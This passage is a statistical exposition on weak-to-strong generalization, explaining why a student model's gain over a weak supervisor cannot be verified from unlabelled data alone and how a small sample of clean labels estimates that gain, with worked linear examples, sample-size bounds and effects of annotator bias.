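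Suppose the student's only feature is x and the supervisor is 1.3x + 0.5v. The probe's error on the supervisor's labels is 0.25 whether the target is x, which has no residual, or x + 0.6v, whose residual is 0.36. The gain is 0.25 in the first case and −0.35 in the second. If the supervisor is x instead, the probe fits its labels perfectly under both targets. Li and Cai prove that even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and any number of students trained on the weak labels, two targets can produce identical observations and opposite gains.

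Another option is to collect true labels only for easy cases, which people can judge reliably. The probe's held-out error on those cases is an upper bound on the residual there, but the concept may be nonlinear only on the hard cases.

A linear probe tested only on easy cases can miss the residual entirely, as the product example shows. The features are x₁ and x₂ and the target is x₁x₂, with x₁ equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose x₂ is always 1 on easy cases, which make up 80% of inputs, and equally likely to be 1 or −1 on the rest. On easy cases the target equals x₁, so a linear probe has no error. Over all inputs, the best linear head is 0.8x₁ and the residual is 0.36. A nonlinear probe trained on the easy cases would not reveal the residual either, because the linear probe already fits those cases perfectly.

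A developer can still get a useful bound on ε if hard cases are rare. Computing the probe's predictions on hard inputs requires no labels, and if both the predictions and the true labels lie between −1 and 1, the squared error on any input is at most 4. If 1% of cases are hard, they add at most 0.04 to the bound. If 20% are hard, they could add 0.8, which would make the bound useless.

Even if we label some hard cases and the probe fails on them, there may still be no residual. Garg's review of the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 describes a Llama-2-70B probe trained on true and false statements about which country a city is in. It was only 37% accurate on negated versions of such statements. But a probe trained on both kinds of statement was 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, so a single linear head can handle negation. The first probe failed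 because it had learned a head that suited only its training data.

In a milder case from the medical study, a simpler linear probe had an AUROC 0.070 higher than logistic regression on the same features, when tested on the style of text furthest from the training data. The simpler probe uses the difference between the average activations of true and false answers. At least some of the drop on that text therefore came from the choice of head, not from a residual.

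To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs true labels for a random sample of the inputs the student will work on, including the hard ones. The developer can also use these labels to estimate the gain without measuring the residual.

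## How many true labels does it take to know whether the student gained?

Without true labels, a developer cannot in general tell whether the student gained, no matter how many unlabelled inputs are available. But only one average is unknown for each supervisor, and a modest random sample of true labels is often enough to estimate it.

### Two targets that look the same without labels

Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the target to show that identical observations can occur with opposite gains. The first situation is the earlier example of an inaccurate supervisor with an even less accurate student, with x₁ and x₂ renamed u and z. Let u, z and v be independent coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, and let the student's features be u and z. Both situations have the same two supervisors, 2u + z + v and −2u + z − v. The target is ½u + v in one situation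 and −½u − v in the other.

Without true labels, the developer can't observe anything that depends on which target is real. The inputs and weak labels are the same whichever target is real, and therefore so are the students, 2u + z and −2u + z. For the first supervisor, the misfit vector is v and the misfit is 1.

| First supervisor and its student | Target ½u + v | Target −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
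| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Residual size | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor minus target | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student minus target | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

For the second supervisor, the two gains are swapped.

The misfit alone therefore cannot certify a gain, because it is the same for a loss of 1 and a gain of 3. Any procedure that uses only the misfit, even a randomised one, reports a gain with the same probability in both cases. Its two error probabilities add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of the targets.

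Knowing the residual size would not help either, because it is 1 for both targets. The values −1 and 3 are the two ends of the range M ± 2√(Mε) from the earlier analysis.

Knowing the first supervisor's error would distinguish these two targets, but Li and Cai give another pair for which it would not. The first supervisor is the best possible head on the feature u alone, and the second is the best possible head on v alone. The target is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z, and the student's only feature is u − v + 2z. Under either target, both supervisors have an error of 5 and the residual size is 10/3. Yet the student's gain over the first supervisor is 1/6 for the first target and −5/2 for the second.

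### The missing average

For any student trained by a linear method, the gain is the average of g², minus the average of s², minus 2⟨f, q⟩. The developer can compute every term except ⟨f, q⟩, the average product of the target f and the misfit vector q.

Li and Cai prove in their identification theorem that two targets give the same gain for every supervisor, and for every weighted average of supervisors, exactly when they have the same average product with each misfit vector. These average products are the only missing information, so there is at most one unknown number per supervisor, however many features the student has. There may be fewer, as in the first example, where the misfit vectors are v and −v and one number determines both gains.

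If the heads are linear and weak labels are unlimited, realizability makes all these numbers zero, so the misfit alone was enough in the first theorem.

The gains do not determine which student is best. If the target is ½u + v, the second supervisor has a gain of 3 and its student has an error of 8.25, while the first supervisor has a gain of −1 and its student has an error of only 4.25. To compare students, the developer needs the average product of the target and the difference between the two students' predictions. Realizability does not determine this number, because both gains are 1 whether the target is ½u or −½u, but the better student changes with the sign.

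### When the supervisors' training rules are known

The supervisors usually learned from true labels, so their outputs carry some information about the target. Li and Cai work out when that information is enough, assuming the developer knows exactly how each supervisor's labels depend on the target. For example, a supervisor might be the best linear head on a known set of features.

A function is hidden if adding it to the target would not change any supervisor's labels. For least squares, ridge regression and similar rules, the weak labels determine all the gains if and only if no student's prediction has a hidden component. If every supervisor uses least squares, this means each student's prediction must be a sum of functions that the supervisors' heads can express.

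Suppose one supervisor's only feature is u, the other's is v, and their labels are u and v. The developer then knows that the target's average product with each of u and v is 1. If the student's only feature is u + v, the student trained on the first supervisor's labels is (u + v)/2, so ⟨f, s⟩ is 1 and ⟨f, q⟩ is 0. The average of g² is 1 and the average of s² is 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. The target may also contain a part that neither supervisor can represent, but it adds equally to the supervisor's error and the student's.

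With a single least-squares supervisor, the condition can only show that the student did not gain. It requires that some head on the supervisor's features could produce the student's prediction. The supervisor already uses the best head on those features, so the student's error is higher by exactly the misfit.

In the example with equal supervisor errors, the condition fails because the student's feature contains z, which neither supervisor has access to. The condition is also hard to rely on in practice, because a supervisor trained on limited data follows its rule only approximately, and Li and Cai note that unlabelled data cannot confirm the rule. Nobody has such a rule for a human supervisor.

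### Estimating the gain from clean labels

The identity G = M + 2⟨q, s − f⟩ holds for any three functions. Suppose the developer draws n inputs at random and obtains a clean label Y for each, equal to the target plus noise that averages to zero at every input. Then

estimated gain = M − 2 · average of (Y − s)·q

is correct on average. The developer computes M from a large set of unlabelled inputs and uses the clean labels only for the second term.

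The estimate does not require linear heads or unlimited weak labels. It also works for a student trained with a weight penalty or by fine-tuning the whole network, with q equal to the weak label minus that student's prediction. However, the clean labels must not have been used to train or choose the student.

In the running example, the target is x + 0.1v, the supervisor is 1.3x + 0.5v and the student is 1.3x. For noiseless labels, the product is

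(Y − s)·q = (−0.3x + 0.1v)(0.5v) = 0.05 − 0.15xv.

Its average is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so the estimate centres on 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, with a standard error of 2 × 0.15/√n = 0.3/√n. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.03. It would be about 0.044 if the labels also had independent noise of variance 0.10.

A more obvious method is to measure both models' squared errors on the clean labels and subtract. The difference on each input is q² − 2(Y − s)·q, so the direct estimate differs from this method only in using M instead of the average of q² over the labelled inputs. This is a case of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few labels with predictions on many unlabelled inputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that such estimates are unbiased even when the predictions are biased. Here the prediction is q², which would equal the difference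 in squared errors if the student were exactly right.

The general method multiplies the predictions by a tunable weight. A weight of 1 gives the direct estimate, and a weight of 0 gives plain subtraction. With a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as plain subtraction. In the running example q² is always 0.25, so the weight makes no difference.

The developer can also measure the labels against something other than the student. For any fixed reference function f₀,

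estimated gain = average of (g − f₀)² − average of (s − f₀)² − 2 · average of (Y − f₀)·q,

where only the last average needs labels. The closer f₀ is to the target, the less the products vary.

The choice of reference matters in the two-target example, where the first supervisor's student is far from either target. When the target is ½u + v, the standard error is 3.6/√n with the student as the reference and 1/√n with f₀ = 0. One noiseless label is enough to tell the two targets apart, because the product of the label and v is positive for one target (0.5 or 1.5) and negative for the other (−0.5 or −1.5).

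### Compared with measuring the residual

The alternative is to fit a probe, use its held-out error as an upper bound on ε, and apply the guarantee G ≥ M − 2√(Mε). Even if the probe gave ε exactly, the guarantee would still have to hold for the worst alignment. The table compares this bound with typical direct estimates when ε is 0.01 and the misfit M is 0.25.

| Target | Supervisor | Gain guaranteed by the exact ε | Direct estimate, 100 noiseless labels |
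|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.1v | 1.3x + 0.5v | 0.15 | 0.15 ± 0.03 |
| x + 0.1w | 1.3x + 0.5v | 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| x + 0.1v | 1.3x − 0.5v | 0.15 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

The direct estimate keeps the sign of the alignment term, so it distinguishes the three cases.

The direct estimate also needs no labels for fitting a probe. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and label noise of 0.10, a probe fitted to 3,001 labels could certify a gain only if the misfit was above 0.90. Suppose a student with those features has an error of 0.10 and always differs from its supervisor by 0.5, so the misfit is 0.25. Regardless of the number of features, the standard error of the direct estimate is then at most 0.045 with 100 labels and 0.008 with 3,001.

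One advantage of a bound on ε is that it applies to every supervisor, including ones that don't exist yet, whereas the direct estimate applies only to one student and one supervisor. The developer can reuse the same clean labels for other pairs, but has to correct for the number of comparisons.

### How the number of labels grows

The number of labels needed to establish the sign of the gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. In the running example, about 32 noiseless labels give an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the gain were 0.015 and the products varied just as much, it would take about 3,100 labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples when the set of unlabelled inputs is fixed. They reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

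Li and Cai prove a version that does not rely on a normal approximation. Suppose there are m supervisors, every gain is at least γ in absolute value, and the products of label error and misfit have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. With one common reference, all the estimated signs are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > 8τ² · log(2m/δ)/γ².

In the running example, τ and γ are both 0.15, so 30 labels are enough for 95% confidence. About 119 labels, four times as many, ensure that the confidence interval excludes zero. Using 50 supervisors instead of one, with the same τ and γ, only about doubles the number of labels required.

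They also prove that no method can do much better in general. Let the misfit vector be v and let the target be 0.45v or 0.55v, so that the gain is 0.1 or −0.1. If the label noise has variance 1, their lower bound is 322 labels for any method that gets the sign of the gain wrong at most 5% of the time. The direct estimate with the reference 0.5v needs 1,083 labels. This is the minimum for this pair of targets, because the direct estimate carries out the optimal test between two Gaussian means.

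The number of labels needed to check more supervisors depends on how similar their misfit vectors are. In simulations by Li and Cai, when all supervisors had the same misfit vector, keeping the chance of any wrong sign at 10% took between 100 and 110 labels as the number of supervisors rose from 2 to 256. When the misfit vectors were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

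A developer who reports only the best-looking supervisor may report a gain that isn't real. If 32 supervisors all have a gain of zero and their estimates are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one ordinary 95% interval lies entirely above zero. The developer can use wider intervals that hold for all the supervisors at once, as the bound above does, or confirm the chosen supervisor's gain on fresh labels.

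Clean labels can also help choose the weights in a mixture of supervisors. The expected excess error over the best mixture is at most v₀²(m − 1)/n, where v₀² bounds the mean squared difference between the label and the reference at any input. With m = 5 supervisors, v₀² = 0.2 and n = 100 labels, the bound is 0.008. The lower bound has the same form, but with the noise variance in place of v₀² and a constant of only 3/256.

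By contrast, 100 clean labels may be far too few to train the student directly. Li and Cai show that if there are 1,000 features and the target is equally likely to lie in any direction in feature space, no method using only those 100 labels can have an average error below 90% of the target's mean square. Real concepts probably depend more on a few dominant directions, which makes direct training easier. Once clean labels are plentiful, it may be better to train on them than to use them to check a student trained on weak labels.

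### Which inputs to label

q is zero wherever the student and supervisor agree, so labels on those inputs add nothing to the estimate of the gain. For yes-or-no answers, the developer can therefore label only the disagreements. Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of inputs and the student is right on 70% of those. The student is then 4 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor. The standard error of the estimated gain is 3.1 points with 100 labels on random inputs, and 0.9 points with 100 labels on randomly chosen disagreements.

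For squared error, the developer can label inputs with large disagreements more often and give each one proportionally less weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of selective labelling with predictions from another model. In experiments on tabular data and images, this combination estimated a model's error more efficiently than existing methods. The experiments estimated the error of one model at a time, but I expect the approach to carry over to the difference in error between two models.

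Even a random sample of the inputs the student will work on may miss a rare group. In the earlier example with 1% rare inputs, the gain was 0.24 overall but −0.75 on the rare ones. A random sample of 100 inputs contains no rare ones 37% of the time. The student is exactly right on all the common inputs, so every product in such a sample is zero, and the developer would report a gain of 0.26 with no apparent uncertainty. That estimate is close to the true average but does not measure the loss on the rare group.

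Fifty noiseless labels from the rare group alone would give an estimate of −0.75 ± 0.14. A random sample would need about 5,000 labels to include that many rare inputs. Labelling only rare inputs requires a way to recognise them without labels. Disagreement between the student and supervisor can identify only half of them, where the two differ by 1.5. On the other half they differ by 0.5, as they do on ordinary inputs.

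The developer may not be able to tell from averages over unlabelled data whether the unavoidable excess error is large. Li and Cai analyse the choice among mixtures of supervisors when inputs fall into groups and the labels have no noise. With n labels, a group that makes up a share p of inputs, and on which the target can be as large as B, adds p · B² · (1 − p)ⁿ to this error. With ten such groups, B² = 1/p and 100 labels, the total is about 0.0003 if each group is 10% of inputs, but about 9 if each is 0.1%. The developer's averages, which are of products of the supervisors' and students' predictions, are the same in both cases.

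### Errors in the clean labels

All of these calculations assume that errors in the clean labels average to zero at each input. If the labels instead have a systematic error b, the estimate centres on

G − 2⟨b, q⟩.

More labels do not remove the extra term, because they only reveal f + b.

In the running example, suppose the annotators who provide the clean labels also overrate v and report x + 0.3v instead of x + 0.1v. Then b is 0.2v, ⟨b, q⟩ is 0.1, and the estimate centres on −0.05 although the true gain is 0.15. The student appears worse than the supervisor because it does not repeat a mistake that the supervisor and the annotators share.

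Errors shared with the student have the opposite effect in this example. If the developer gets the "clean" labels from another model whose predictions match the student's, then Y − s is always zero and the estimate is 0.25, the full misfit.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, a systematic error in the labels shifts the estimate by at most 2√M times the error's root-mean-square size. If the misfit M is 0.25 and the gain is 0.15, a root-mean-square error below 0.15 cannot reverse the estimate's sign. A developer who can bound the annotators' systematic error, perhaps by having experts carefully recheck a few labels, can widen the confidence interval by the largest shift that error could cause.
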